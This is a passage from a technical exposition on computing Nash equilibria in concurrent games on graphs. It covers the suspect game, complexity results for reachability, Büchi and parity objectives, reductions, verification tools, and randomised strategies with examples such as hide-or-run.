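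4. Turn this play and Eve's winning strategy into strategies for the original players.

If step 3 fails for every *L*, the game has no pure equilibrium.

The graph of the suspect game is the same for every *L*, so we need to build it only once. Eve's task in step 2 depends on the players' objectives.

| Objective | What Eve has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Reachability | keep the token away from the targets of losers who are still suspects |
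| Büchi | let the token visit such targets only finitely often |
| Safety | for each loser, either visit a forbidden state or clear the loser of suspicion |
| Co-Büchi | for each loser, either visit forbidden states again and again or clear the loser |

The rule for reachability has to be this strict. A loser who has reached a target might still be cleared later, but Adam can prevent this by obeying from then on. Eve therefore has a safety objective, and the backward computation for turn-based games finds her winning positions. When the players have safety objectives, Eve also has to remember which losers she has already dealt with. For co-Büchi objectives, she can deal with the losers in rotation.

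For safety objectives, step 3 needs the same small change as the turn-based method. Once the token has visited a player's forbidden state, later punishments can ignore that player.

Step 3 has to consider only finitely many candidates because, by the bound mentioned at the start, a finite stretch and a loop of at most *n*² states each are enough in a game with *n* states. Given any equilibrium outcome, we can list its states in order of first appearance and build a shorter play that reaches them in the same order. Between one new state and the next, this play passes only through states it has already visited, without repeating any on the way. The finite stretch therefore needs at most 1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 states. We build the loop in the same way from the states that recur forever, then add at most *n* − 1 more states to return to its start. Each part then has at most 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2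 states, which is never more than *n*².

The shorter play is also an equilibrium outcome. Each of its steps copies a step of the original play at which the token had visited the same set of states. The players make the same moves as at the original step and respond to any deviation as they would have there. After a deviation, the token visits the same states overall, and the same states infinitely often, as it would have after that deviation in the original play, so the deviator gains no more than they would have there.

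This argument fails if a player cares how many times the token visits a state. Bouyer and colleagues consider objectives such as visiting two sets of states equally often. The difference between the two numbers of visits can then act as a counter, and two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so the existence problem is undecidable for such objectives. The theorem about the suspect game still holds, but it only reduces the existence problem to a problem about the suspect game, which we still need a way to solve.

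For Büchi objectives, Bouyer and colleagues extend Ummels's method of repeatedly splitting the graph, because trying every candidate play would be slow. Besides deleting states, they delete the move from one state to another if every joint action that causes it would let a loser escape punishment.

The same search can look for good equilibria, such as those in Bhaduri's problems. To find an equilibrium with at least five winners, we count the winners on each candidate play. To find one with a maximal set of winners, we check that no play, equilibrium or not, has all the same winners and at least one more.

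The strategies in step 4 are easy to read off. While the token follows the agreed play, each player does their part of the joint actions found in step 3. After a deviation, every player can work out the suspects from the plan and the states visited, and does their part of the joint action Eve would propose at the current position. The players need to remember only their place in the agreed play or, after a deviation, the set of suspects and whatever information Eve's strategy requires.

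### Why there are not too many sets of suspects

The suspect game is not huge as long as the input lists every entry of every transition table, even though twenty players can form more than a million different sets.

Suppose the first deviation happens at a state *s* and leaves *k* suspects. Each suspect had at least two actions at *s*, the planned one and the one that would explain the deviation, so the table at *s* has at least 2^*k* entries. Every later set of suspects is a subset of these *k* players, so there are at most 2^*k* such sets. Their number is therefore no larger than the table at *s*, which is already part of the input.

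Write *S* for the number of states and *T* for the total size of the tables. Bouyer and colleagues bound the number of reachable positions, Eve's and Adam's together, by

(*S* + *T*) · (1 + (*S* + *T*) · *T*).

The actual number can be much smaller. In the five-state game without the veto, we can ignore positions with no suspects, since Eve has already won there. Of the 35 possible pairs of a state and a nonempty set of suspects, only 11 can occur.

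The same argument keeps safety objectives manageable. After a deviation, Eve only has to track which of the *k* suspects have lost, so her record can take at most 2ᵏ forms.

If formulas instead of tables describe the moves, a state with many suspects may have a very short description, and the argument no longer works. Bouyer and colleagues show that the constrained existence problem is then PSPACE-hard for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives.

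### Checking an equilibrium somebody else has found

Checking whether a given strategy for each player forms an equilibrium is easier than searching for an equilibrium, because once all strategies but one are fixed, only one player still has a choice.

Suppose each strategy is a finite machine that reads the history and outputs an action. We run all the machines together until a combination of the token's state and the machines' memories repeats, which gives the play and its losers. For each loser *i*, we build a graph whose nodes combine a state of the game with the memories of all the other players' machines, and whose edges correspond to *i*'s actions. The strategies form an equilibrium if and only if no loser has a winning path in their own graph. A winning path is one that reaches a target for a reachability objective, or a target that lies on a cycle for a Büchi objective.

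In the five-state game, suppose A and B plan to pick 0 and C plans to move to *x*, so the token ends in *m*. A's graph has two paths, one to *m* and one through *d* to *x*. A wins on the second path, so these plans are not an equilibrium, and we don't need to look at B's graph.

These graphs can become large when many players have long memories. If four opponents each have a machine with ten memory states, there can be 10,000 combinations of memory states for every state of the game. Strategies from the suspect game avoid this growth because all the players remember the same thing, so their memories always change together.

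*A Tool for the Automated Verification of Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games* describes a program for this kind of check. Users write the system in the modelling language Reactive Modules and give each player's goal as a formula of temporal logic, a logic for describing how systems behave over time.

### Programs that search

*PRALINE* is a program that Romain Brenguier, who helped devise the suspect game, wrote at LSV, a French computer science laboratory. It computes pure equilibria in games where each state gives each player a number, and each player tries to maximize the largest number they receive infinitely often. A Büchi objective is the special case where target states give 1 and all other states give 0.

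One of its examples is the wireless channel with two users, a game with 5 states and 10 transitions. The program reports a single solution, in which both users succeed. The person running the program can then play Adam. The program prints the suspects and Eve's proposed joint action, and the person either accepts the next state or types in another.

Another example is the earlier game in which two devices, here phones, choose their transmission power. They start at level 0 and can never lower their power. The game has 9 states and 25 transitions. The program finds both kinds of equilibrium, and each phone gets 110 if they settle at level 1 and 94 if they settle at level 2. If they have agreed on level 1 and phone 1 goes on to level 2, its payoff rises to 131. The program identifies phone 1 as the suspect, and Eve proposes that phone 2 also go to level 2. Both then get 94, so phone 1 would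 have done better to stay at level 1. The punishment is also better for phone 2 than staying at level 1, where it would get only about 77 by the example's payoff formula.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* describes a program called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), which is unrelated to the player Eve. Players' goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, such as "eventually reach this corner". EVE can decide whether an equilibrium exists, check whether a statement holds in some or all equilibria, and construct strategies. It first turns the goals into parity objectives, which can make the game doubly exponential in the size of the goals. Then it tries each possible set of winners, deletes the moves that would let a loser escape punishment, and looks for a play that satisfies all the winners. Strategies in EVE can depend on past actions, so it doesn't need to track several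 suspects.

The paper illustrates the program with two robots on a 4 by 4 grid with obstacles. Each starts in a corner, has to reach the opposite corner and must move at every step. In one layout, no equilibrium gets both robots to their goals without a collision. One robot can let the other pass by stepping back and forth between two cells, but the other has no safe place to do the same. In a second layout both have such a place, and a safe equilibrium exists. The paper reports that EVE compares favourably with other tools for similar problems.

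*Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Priced Games*, by Klimoš, Larsen and colleagues, takes a different approach. In these games, every move costs each player something until that player reaches a goal, and the total is the player's payoff. The paper constructs an automaton that accepts exactly the plays that are equilibrium outcomes. To find an equilibrium with some further property, we can then look for an accepted play that has that property.

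### When players see less, or can talk

In the suspect game, the players always know where the token is. Bouyer's games with a public signal, such as the earlier one with yellow and green signals, drop this assumption. The players may then be unsure both of who deviated and of where the token is.

Bouyer's epistemic game handles this by recording, for each player who might have deviated, the set of states where the token could be if that player were responsible. Like the suspect game, it is a turn-based game between Eve and Adam, and Eve's winning strategies correspond to equilibria. If the signal is the new state, this is the setting of the suspect game.

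This leads to algorithms when the public signals alone determine everyone's payoff. If a player's payoff also depends on that player's own hidden actions, the problem can become undecidable. Bouyer proves this for the constrained existence problem when payoffs are long-run averages. According to the EVE paper, the existence problem is also undecidable for games with temporal goals, imperfect information and more than two players.

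Players can also have more information than in the suspect game without seeing everything. In *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism*, Patricia Bouyer and Nathan Thomasset let all players see the states, but each player sees the actions and receives the messages of only their neighbours. This is the setting of the suspect game if nobody has neighbours, and all actions are visible if everybody is everybody's neighbour.

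In one example, players 0 and 1 always get nothing. Players 2, 3 and 4 each get 1 if they follow the plan, but any one of them can raise all three payoffs to 2 by deviating repeatedly. Players 0 and 1 can stop this by sending the token to an end state where the deviator gets 0 and the other two get 2. There is one such state for each of the three, so if players 0 and 1 punish the wrong player, the deviator gets 2 instead of 1.

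Whether this plan can be an equilibrium outcome depends on who sees whom. Suppose player 0 sees player 4, player 4 sees player 3, and player 1 hears from player 0. If player 4 deviates, player 0 sees it and tells player 1. If player 3 deviates, the news reaches player 1 through players 4 and 0. Nobody sees player 2, but if no report of a deviation arrives in time, player 2 must be responsible. The plan is therefore an equilibrium outcome. In another network, player 0 sees player 4, but nobody can tell a deviation by player 2 from one by player 3, so the plan is not an equilibrium outcome there.

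Bouyer and Thomasset prove that whenever an equilibrium exists, there is one with the same payoffs in which players send no messages until the token leaves the agreed play. The deviator's neighbours then broadcast the deviator's name, and everyone who hears it passes it on.

This version of the epistemic game records, for each possible deviator, which players have heard the deviator's name and whom the others still suspect. Eve proposes a joint action for each possible deviator, but a player who can't tell two cases apart must get the same action in both. The number of Eve's positions is polynomial in the size of the tables, but the number of her possible proposals is not, because it can be exponential in the square of the number of players. For a fixed number of players, the whole game is polynomial in size.

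### Why nobody may toss a coin

All these constructions assume that strategies are pure and that a joint action determines the next state. Without these assumptions, an unexpected state no longer proves that somebody deviated.

Suppose three devices take turns on a wireless channel that loses one message in ten because of noise. When a message is lost, the cause may be noise or interference from one of the two waiting devices. If the devices punish every loss, they soon punish one that did nothing wrong. If they ignore losses, a device can interfere without being punished. They would have to weigh how likely each explanation is, but a set of suspects doesn't include these probabilities. Adam also becomes too strong, because he could choose noise in every round, even though that has probability zero.

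Randomised strategies cause the same difficulty, as in the earlier example of the device that transmits five times in a row. Step 3 also fails, because it searches for a single play and a profile no longer produces one.

PRISM, a program that analyses systems with chance, includes an example called *power control* that extends the two-phone game in this direction. The example also gives the phones limited energy, and a phone that runs out no longer interferes with the other. The suspect game can't handle the example's chance moves. No extension of the suspect game could decide whether an equilibrium exists in every game with chance moves, or in every game with randomised strategies, because both problems are undecidable.

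## Compare the cost of the two kinds of game

The suspect game takes longer to explain than the turn-based method, but that does not mean equilibria are harder to compute when moves are simultaneous. The table below gives the complexity of both problems for pure strategies. In the concurrent columns, players see only the states, and the size of a game includes its transition tables, written out in full.

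| Objective | Existence, turn-based | Constrained, turn-based | Existence, concurrent | Constrained, concurrent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability | always yes | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | always yes | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | always yes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Co-Büchi | always yes | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
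| Parity | always yes | NP-complete | P∥NP-complete | P∥NP-complete |
| Muller | always yes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The concurrent results are from Bouyer and colleagues. For turn-based games, Alluwaym and colleagues list the constrained results for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi, and Ummels proved the one for parity. The turn-based Muller problem is PSPACE-hard because, when two players have opposite objectives, one of them wins in some equilibrium exactly when that player can force a win, and deciding whether a player can do so is PSPACE-hard for Muller objectives. The problem is in PSPACE because the algorithm for concurrent games also works on turn-based ones and uses only polynomial memory.

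The constrained problem has the same complexity in both kinds of game for every objective except parity. Simultaneous moves mainly affect the existence problem, which is trivial in turn-based games but as hard as the constrained problem when players move simultaneously.

### Turning a demand into a question of existence

We can see why the two concurrent columns agree by making a small addition to the start of a game. Suppose we want to know whether a game *G* has an equilibrium from *s* in which player *i* wins. We add a helper player H, who has no choices in *G*, and two states, *gate* and *exit*. At *gate*, *i* and H each pick 0 or 1.

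| At *gate* | H picks 0 | H picks 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *i* picks 0 | *exit* | *s* |
| *i* picks 1 | *s* | *exit* |

If the token reaches *exit*, it stays there, and *i* wins and H loses. If the token goes to *s*, H wins whatever happens afterwards. Bouyer and colleagues prove that the larger game has an equilibrium from *gate* exactly when *G* has one from *s* in which *i* wins.

Suppose first that *G* has such an equilibrium. Let *i* and H plan different picks, and let everyone then follow the equilibrium of *G*. Both *i* and H win, so neither can gain by changing strategy. The other players make choices only inside *G*, where they can't gain by changing strategy either.

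Now suppose the larger game has an equilibrium. Its play can't end in *exit*, because H could then switch picks and win. So the token goes to *s*. Player *i* must win there, since otherwise *i* could switch picks and win at *exit*. The strategies from *s* onwards are an equilibrium of *G*, since anyone who could gain by deviating in *G* could gain in the same way in the larger game.

If several players have to win, we place a gate for each of them in sequence, with the same helper, H, at every gate. H can get past all the gates by changing only their own moves, so no equilibrium ends at any exit. Each player who has to win adds two states and five table entries.

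The objectives also keep the same type. For reachability, we add each exit to the targets of the player who wins there and make *s* the only target of H. The earlier game with players C and D used a gate of this kind.

A gate can require a player to win but not to lose. To require that a player with a parity objective loses, we can add a new player with the opposite objective, which is also a parity objective, and require the new player to win. This does not always work for other objectives. If each player wants to meet several Büchi objectives at once, Bouyer and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is NP-complete, but they show only that the existence problem is P-hard and in NP. Their hard case for the constrained problem is finding an equilibrium in which every player loses.

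### Why reachability is hard

Bouyer and colleagues show that the constrained problem is NP-hard for reachability. Like Ummels, they start from the problem of making every clause in a list true. Here is a list of three clauses, with one player for each.

| Player | Clause | Targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | *x* or *y* or *z* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| C2 | not *x* or not *y* | *not x*, *not y* |
| C3 | not *y* or *z* | *not y*, *z* |

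Another player, the chooser, makes all the moves. The chooser sends the token to *x* or *not x*, then to *y* or *not y*, then to *z* or *not z*, and then the game ends. If the token visits *x*, *not y* and *not z*, all three clause players win. If it visits *x*, *y* and *z*, C2 loses. In general, all the clause players can win together exactly when some setting of the variables makes every clause hold.

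We can let the chooser win every play, as Bhaduri does. Then no player can gain by deviating, because the chooser already wins and the clause players have no choices. Every strategy profile is therefore an equilibrium, but the constrained problem is still NP-hard. The whole difficulty is finding a play on which the required players win, so it also arises in turn-based games.

Adding one gate for each clause player turns this into an existence problem. Suppose the list contains two clauses, *x* and not *x*. If the chooser goes to *x*, the player for not *x* loses and would rather exit at their own gate. H would then switch picks to get back into the game, and the cycle would repeat forever. The game has no equilibrium because no setting of *x* satisfies both clauses.

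Both problems are in NP, because we can guess a play of the bounded length described earlier and use the suspect game to check it in polynomial time. With a fixed number of players, both can be solved in polynomial time, as is the case for co-Büchi objectives in turn-based games.

For safety objectives, we can turn each clause player's targets into forbidden states. A clause then holds exactly when its player loses, so we need an equilibrium in which all the clause players lose. A gate can't enforce this. Bouyer and colleagues put the matching pennies at the end of the game instead. We can do this by having the chooser play one round against each clause player in turn after the last variable. If the picks are equal, the token goes to a state *u* and stays there. If they differ, it moves on to the next round, and after the last round it goes to a state *t*. The chooser has to avoid *u*, and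 the clause players have to avoid *t* as well as their forbidden states.

Every equilibrium ends in *t*, because the chooser can always reach it by changing picks. A clause player who had not lost before the first round could change picks, send the token to *u* and win. So in an equilibrium all the clause players have lost before the first round, which means every clause holds.

### Why Büchi objectives are easier

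The reduction fails for Büchi objectives. Suppose the token returns to the start after the last variable, and each clause player wants to visit their targets infinitely often. With the clauses *x* and *not x*, the chooser can go to *x* in odd rounds and to *not x* in even rounds, so both clause players win although no assignment satisfies both clauses. If instead the chooser could never undo a choice, states visited along the way would not count, because a Büchi objective depends only on the states visited infinitely often.

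The splitting method described earlier uses the fact that visiting more states infinitely often can only add winners, and each added winner leaves Eve with one fewer player to hold back. When two loops overlap, we can therefore merge them instead of choosing between them.

With co-Büchi objectives, adding states to the loop can only create more losers, so we want a small loop. But the intersection of two loops need not be a loop, and a graph can have exponentially many loops that contain no smaller one. Choosing among them is NP-hard, as Ummels's clause game for co-Büchi objectives shows. The only requirement in that game is that the chooser wins, so adding a single gate turns it into the problem of whether an equilibrium exists.

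### Why parity objectives get harder

For parity objectives, simultaneous moves do raise the complexity of the constrained problem. P∥NP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may send one batch of questions to an NP solver and get all the answers at once. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.

In a turn-based game, only one player is a suspect after a deviation, so the others only have to stop that player from meeting a single parity objective. If they can do this, they can do it with stationary strategies, which we can check in polynomial time. A proposed equilibrium can therefore include the strategies that punish deviations, so the problem is in NP.

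With simultaneous moves there may be two suspects, and one punishment has to make both lose. Bouyer and colleagues construct a game in which such a punishment exists exactly when no setting of the variables satisfies a given list of clauses. A punisher repeatedly names a clause, and the two suspects each pick a number. The two numbers together select one of the clause's three parts, and the token visits the corresponding state. Either suspect could get any part by changing only their own number.

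The variables have a fixed order, and the suspects' objectives depend on the first one with a state that recurs forever. Both suspects lose if its true and false states both recur, but one suspect wins if only one of the states does.

Suppose no assignment satisfies all the clauses. The punisher gives each variable the value that the token last visited and names a clause that is false under this assignment. Every literal in that clause is false, so whichever one the suspects choose, visiting it flips the variable's value. Every variable that the token visits infinitely often therefore changes value infinitely often, and both suspects lose.

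If some setting satisfies all the clauses, a deviator can always steer the token to a part of the clause that is true under that setting. The play then never visits both states of any variable, so one of the suspects wins. Either suspect could have produced this play alone, so the winner has a profitable deviation.

Checking the punishment therefore means checking that a list of clauses can't be satisfied, and nobody knows a short proof of that in general. Choosing the agreed play can require a list to be satisfiable. Bouyer and colleagues combine the two to encode the question of whether a collection contains an even number of satisfiable lists, which is P∥NP-complete.

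This extra complexity arises because the players cannot see each other's actions. If they could, they would know who deviated and would have to defeat only one parity objective at a time. The argument for turn-based games would then apply, and the constrained problem would be in NP.

### What counts as the size of the game

An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tables can be exponential in the number of players. If ten players have two actions each at a single state, the state's table has 1,024 entries, and the earlier bound on the size of the suspect game is about a billion positions. With twenty players, the bound is about a billion billion, although the actual number of positions may be far smaller.

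Many tables follow a short rule. If ten devices share a channel, the next state may depend only on whether exactly one transmits. We could then replace the table with a list of conditions, each paired with a state, and the token would move to the state paired with the first condition that holds. The constrained problem is PSPACE-hard for games written this way. Bouyer and colleagues prove this by encoding formulas such as "for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that all these clauses hold", which can alternate "for every" and "there is" any number of times.

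The game has one prover and, for each variable *x*ₖ, two more players, Aₖ and Bₖ. The agreed play goes straight to a state where the prover wins and everyone else loses, but any of the other players can deviate to keep the game going. The game then goes through the variables one by one. The deviator sets those that follow "for every", and the prover sets those that follow "there is".

The conditions depend on whether an odd number of players take a certain action, so any single player can change the result, and the next state gives little information about who did. It only rules out Bₖ as the deviator if *x*ₖ becomes true, and Aₖ if *x*ₖ becomes false, so the set of suspects records the value of every variable.

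Finally, the deviator names a clause and the prover points to one of its parts. If the part is *x*ₖ, then Bₖ can send the token to a state where the prover loses and every other player wins. When *x*ₖ is true, Bₖ cannot be the deviator, so it follows the plan and does not send the token there. When *x*ₖ is false, Bₖ may be the deviator, so it can send the token there and win. Aₖ has the same role for parts of the form "not *x*ₖ". The prover therefore wins in some equilibrium exactly when the formula is true.

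This game would be exponentially larger than the formula if its tables were written out in full. If they are written compactly, we can use it to prove that the constrained problem is PSPACE-hard even for Büchi objectives, although the same problem takes polynomial time with full tables. Compact descriptions don't cause this hardness in turn-based games, because we can expand their conditions into tables in polynomial time. So if we measure games by their shortest descriptions, simultaneous moves make the constrained Büchi problem harder, unless P equals PSPACE.

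### Equilibria with more winners

Bhaduri finds that looking for an equilibrium with at least a given number of winners is about as hard as the constrained problem. This search is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, takes polynomial time for Büchi and is PSPACE-complete for Muller. For parity, it is NP-hard and in P∥NP.

For Büchi objectives, Bhaduri's procedure needs a correction. The procedure takes each maximal set of states in which the token can travel from any state to any other, and tests whether exactly the players with a target in that set can win in equilibrium. This can miss equilibria in which the token stays in a smaller loop, as in the following game, which starts at *p*.

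| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Büchi target of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | A | *p*, *q* | A |
| *q* | C | *p*, *w* | B |
| *w* | nobody | *w* | C |

The largest such sets are {*p*, *q*} and {*w*}. No equilibrium has exactly A and B as winners, because C would move from *q* to *w*. None has C as the only winner, because A would stay at *p*. But if A always stays at *p*, the result is an equilibrium with one winner, which the procedure misses. The splitting method deletes *q*, from which C can force a win, and finds the loop at *p*. Every equilibrium loop lies inside one of the sets the splitting method returns, and that set has at least as many winners as the loop. Counting the winners of those sets therefore solves the problem in polynomial time, as Bhaduri states.

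Bhaduri also considers Pareto-optimal equilibria, where no other play lets all the same players win along with at least one more. The paper lists this problem as NP-hard and in P^NP for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives. Unlike in P∥NP, each question in P^NP may depend on earlier answers.

Neither proof quite matches the definition. For the upper bound, Bhaduri compares the number of winners instead of the sets of winners. Suppose one player chooses between a state where only they win and a state where three others win. In the only equilibrium outcome, that player wins alone. This outcome is Pareto-optimal because no play lets anyone else win alongside them, but Bhaduri's procedure rejects it because another play has three winners.

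For the lower bound, Bhaduri uses games like the clause game without gates, in which every profile is an equilibrium. Such a game always has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, whether or not all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

For reachability, the clause game with gates restores the lower bound, because it has either no equilibrium or one in which every player wins. For the upper bound, we can guess an equilibrium and then use an NP solver to check whether some play has all the same winners and at least one more. This puts the problem in NP^NP, which may be larger than P^NP.

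For Büchi objectives, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as Bhaduri states. Every maximal set of winners belongs to a strongly connected component, so we need to solve at most one constrained problem per component.

### Games with prices

In the priced games of Klimoš and colleagues, each player wants to reach a goal at the lowest possible cost. Deciding whether some equilibrium keeps every player's cost within a given bound is NP-complete for both turn-based and concurrent games. Without bounds, an equilibrium always exists in turn-based games, but deciding whether one exists in concurrent games is NP-complete. The pattern is the same for reachability without prices.

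Here two players are enough for NP-hardness. Klimoš and colleagues encode the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. For each number, player 1 decides which of the two players pays it. At the end, player 2 can let player 1 finish for free or charge player 1 a further 16, the sum of all the numbers. The bounds are 11 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. Since the costs add up to at least 16, an equilibrium within the bounds must have player 1 pay exactly 11, by taking 3 and 8, and player 2 pay 5. Player 2 deters player 1 from choosing any other split by planning to charge the 16 if that happens.

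The paper removes the bounds *b*₁ and *b*₂ by adding one simultaneous choice at the start. Each entry gives the costs of player 1 and player 2, and every pair of choices except A with X ends the game at once.

| | Player 1 picks A | Player 1 picks B | Player 1 picks C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 2 picks X | play the original game | *b*₁, 1 | *b*₁ + 1, 0 |
| Player 2 picks Y | 1, *b*₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

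In every entry that ends the game, one player would rather switch. With B and X, for instance, player 2 would switch to Y to lower their cost from 1 to 0. In an equilibrium the players must therefore enter the original game. If player 1's cost there were more than *b*₁, player 1 would switch to B, and if player 2's cost were more than *b*₂, player 2 would switch to Y. So the larger game has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one within the bounds.

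## Allow random choices in two-player games

In matching pennies neither player can force a win, but either can choose by tossing a fair coin and win half the time whatever the other does. Random choices can therefore give players guarantees that pure strategies can't. Let A and B again have opposite objectives, and suppose that both may randomise.

If A picks a strategy σ and B replies with the strategy τ that is worst for A, the highest winning probability that A can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, is

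sup_σ inf_τ P(A wins when the players use σ and τ).

If B must commit first and A replies, the corresponding number is inf_τ sup_σ of the same probability, which is at least as large. Donald Martin proved in 1998 that the two numbers are equal for every Borel objective, provided each player has finitely many actions at each state. This common number is A's value, and B's value is 1 minus it.

The condition on actions is necessary. Suppose A and B each name a whole number. The larger number wins, and B wins ties. Whatever randomised strategy A uses, B can name a number so large that A almost never exceeds it, so A can't guarantee any winning probability above 0. The same holds for B with the roles swapped, so the game has no value.

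In the earlier four-state game, the pure methods showed only that neither player can force a win from *s1* or *s2*. Both states have value 1/2. At *s2* the players play matching pennies, and at *s1* B can play *b1*, which sends the token to *s2*. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that in turn-based games without chance, every value is 0 or 1.

Martin's theorem does not provide a strategy that attains the value, and there may not be one.

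### Three ways to have a value of 1

In each of the following games, A and B repeatedly pick 0 or 1 at the same moment. Each column heading gives A's pick, then B's. If they play again forever, A loses.

| Game | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open door | A wins | A wins | play again | A loses |
| Snowball | A wins | play again | play again | A wins |
| Hide-or-run | play again | A wins | A wins | A loses |

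In the open-door game, A wins *surely* by picking 0, meaning that A wins every play that can result. Randomising never helps a player to win surely, because if every play that a randomised strategy allows is a win, A can also win with a pure strategy that always picks one of the allowed actions. The states from which A wins surely are therefore A's winning region.

In the snowball game with two windows, A has no winning pure strategy. But if A tosses a coin to choose a window before each throw, every throw hits with probability 1/2 wherever B stands. B escapes *n* throws with probability 1/2ⁿ, so A wins with probability 1, which is called winning *almost surely*. An endless run of misses is possible, but it has probability zero. On average, A needs two throws.

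In hide-or-run, A can win with probability as close to 1 as A likes but can't reach 1. De Alfaro and colleagues call this winning *limit surely*.

### Hide-or-run

Player A hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, and player B has a single snowball. In each round A hides (0) or runs (1), while B waits (0) or throws (1). If A runs and B waits, A gets home. If A runs and B throws, A loses. If A hides and B throws, the snowball is gone and A can walk home safely. If A hides and B waits, nothing changes.

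Suppose A runs with probability ε in each round. B only has to decide when to throw. If B never throws, A runs sooner or later with probability 1 and gets home. If B throws in round *n*, A loses only by hiding in the first *n* − 1 rounds and running in round *n*, which has probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ · ε.

This probability is largest, at ε, when B throws at once. A randomised plan for B is a random choice of *n*, so it does no better. A therefore wins with probability at least 1 − ε. A can make ε as small as it likes, so the value is 1.

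No strategy of A wins with probability 1. If A never runs, B waits forever and A never gets home. Otherwise, there is a first round in which A runs with positive probability *r*. If B waits until that round and then throws, A loses with probability *r*.

Hide-or-run therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even in randomised strategies. In an equilibrium, A would have to win with probability 1, because otherwise A could do better by running with a small enough probability. B could not lower A's chance of winning by deviating, so A's strategy would win with probability 1 whatever B did, but A has no such strategy. In their paper on mixed equilibria, Bouyer and colleagues prove the same for a version of the game with rewards on the end states.

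For any two players with opposite objectives, the argument shows that an exact equilibrium exists from a state if and only if both players have strategies that attain the value there. When A wants to reach a target, only A can lack such a strategy. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, recall that the player avoiding the target always has an optimal stationary strategy, and that A has a stationary strategy within ε of the value for every ε > 0. Since stationary strategies ignore the past, the value of a reachability game is the same whether or not players see each other's actions.

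In hide-or-run, every strategy of B is optimal, because B's value is 0. But B may want to keep A's chance of winning below 1, and no stationary strategy does this. If the strategy throws with positive probability in each round, A can hide until B throws, and if it never throws, A can run. De Alfaro and colleagues give B a strategy that counts rounds and waits in round *k* with probability 2^(−1/2ᵏ). These probabilities multiply to 1/2, so if A hides forever, B never throws half the time, and A wins only the other half. If A ever runs, B may hit A, because B has a positive chance of throwing in every round.

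### How to find out which kind of win is possible

The backward computation described earlier finds the states from which A wins surely. De Alfaro and colleagues compute the other two sets in quadratic time.

To find where A wins almost surely, their algorithm first looks for states from which B can surely keep the token away from the target. A must not risk entering them, so the algorithm deletes them together with all states from which A can't be sure of avoiding them. It also forbids every action of A that could lead to a deleted state. With fewer actions available to A, B may be able to keep the token away from the target from more states, so the algorithm repeats these steps on what is left. When nothing changes, A wins almost surely from the remaining states by choosing at random among the remaining actions.

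In hide-or-run, the algorithm first deletes the state where A has lost, which means A may no longer run. B can then wait forever, so the algorithm deletes the hiding state too. In the snowball game, it deletes nothing.

For limit-sure winning, A may accept a small risk of losing. The algorithm checks whether A can make progress in a round arbitrarily many times more likely than a loss, whatever B does. If A runs with probability ε and B throws, A escapes with probability 1 − ε and loses with probability ε. The ratio (1 − ε)/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the hiding state passes this test. In a single round of matching pennies, B can always make a loss at least as likely as a win, so *start* fails it.

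For a player who wants to avoid a target, all three kinds of win coincide even when moves are simultaneous. Suppose B can't surely avoid the target from some state. If A chooses moves uniformly at random in every round, then whatever B does, the token has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the target within as many rounds as there are states. B's winning probability therefore stays a fixed distance below 1.

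### An irrational value

Now change one entry of hide-or-run. If both players pick 0, they play again only with probability 1/2, and otherwise A loses. Write *v* for A's value. A's winning chances are then:

| | B picks 0 | B picks 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A picks 0 | *v*/2 | 1 |
| A picks 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A picks 0 with probability *p*, A wins with probability *p* · *v*/2 + (1 − *p*) when B picks 0 and with probability *p* when B picks 1. B will choose whichever is smaller, so A does best to make them equal, which gives *p* = 1/(2 − *v*/2). A's winning probability is then also *p*, and therefore

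*v* = 1/(2 − *v*/2), or *v*² − 4*v* + 2 = 0.

The solutions are 2 + √2, which is too large to be a probability, and 2 − √2, about 0.586, which is the value of the game. A attains it by picking 0 with probability 2 − √2 in every round. The value and the probability in A's optimal strategy are both irrational, even though the only fraction in the rules is 1/2.

We can replace the random entry with a new state where the players pick 0 or 1 again. The game returns to the first state if the picks agree, and A loses if they differ. Either player can make these outcomes equally likely by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the new state also has value *v*/2.

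For the original hide-or-run, the same calculation gives *v* = 1/(2 − *v*), whose only solution is 1. When an equation like this has several solutions, the value is the smallest, which *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) proves for games with a single undecided state. For example, if the token always stays where it is, the equation is *v* = *v*, which every number from 0 to 1 solves, but the value is 0 because A never reaches the target.

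Value iteration approximates the value by starting from 0 and substituting repeatedly. For the changed game this gives 0.5, 0.571, 0.583, and so on, and settles quickly. For hide-or-run it gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and after *n* steps *n*/(*n* + 1), which is A's best chance of getting home within *n* rounds. With more states it can be far slower. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) prove in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* that the number of steps needed for a useful approximation can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states *k*, like 2 to the power 2ᵏ.

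Value iteration also gives no sign of when to stop, because it approaches the value only from below. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) solves this by also computing better and better strategies for B. Each strategy gives an upper bound on A's chance of winning, and the computation can stop once the upper and lower bounds are within ε of each other.

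### Taking turns with chance

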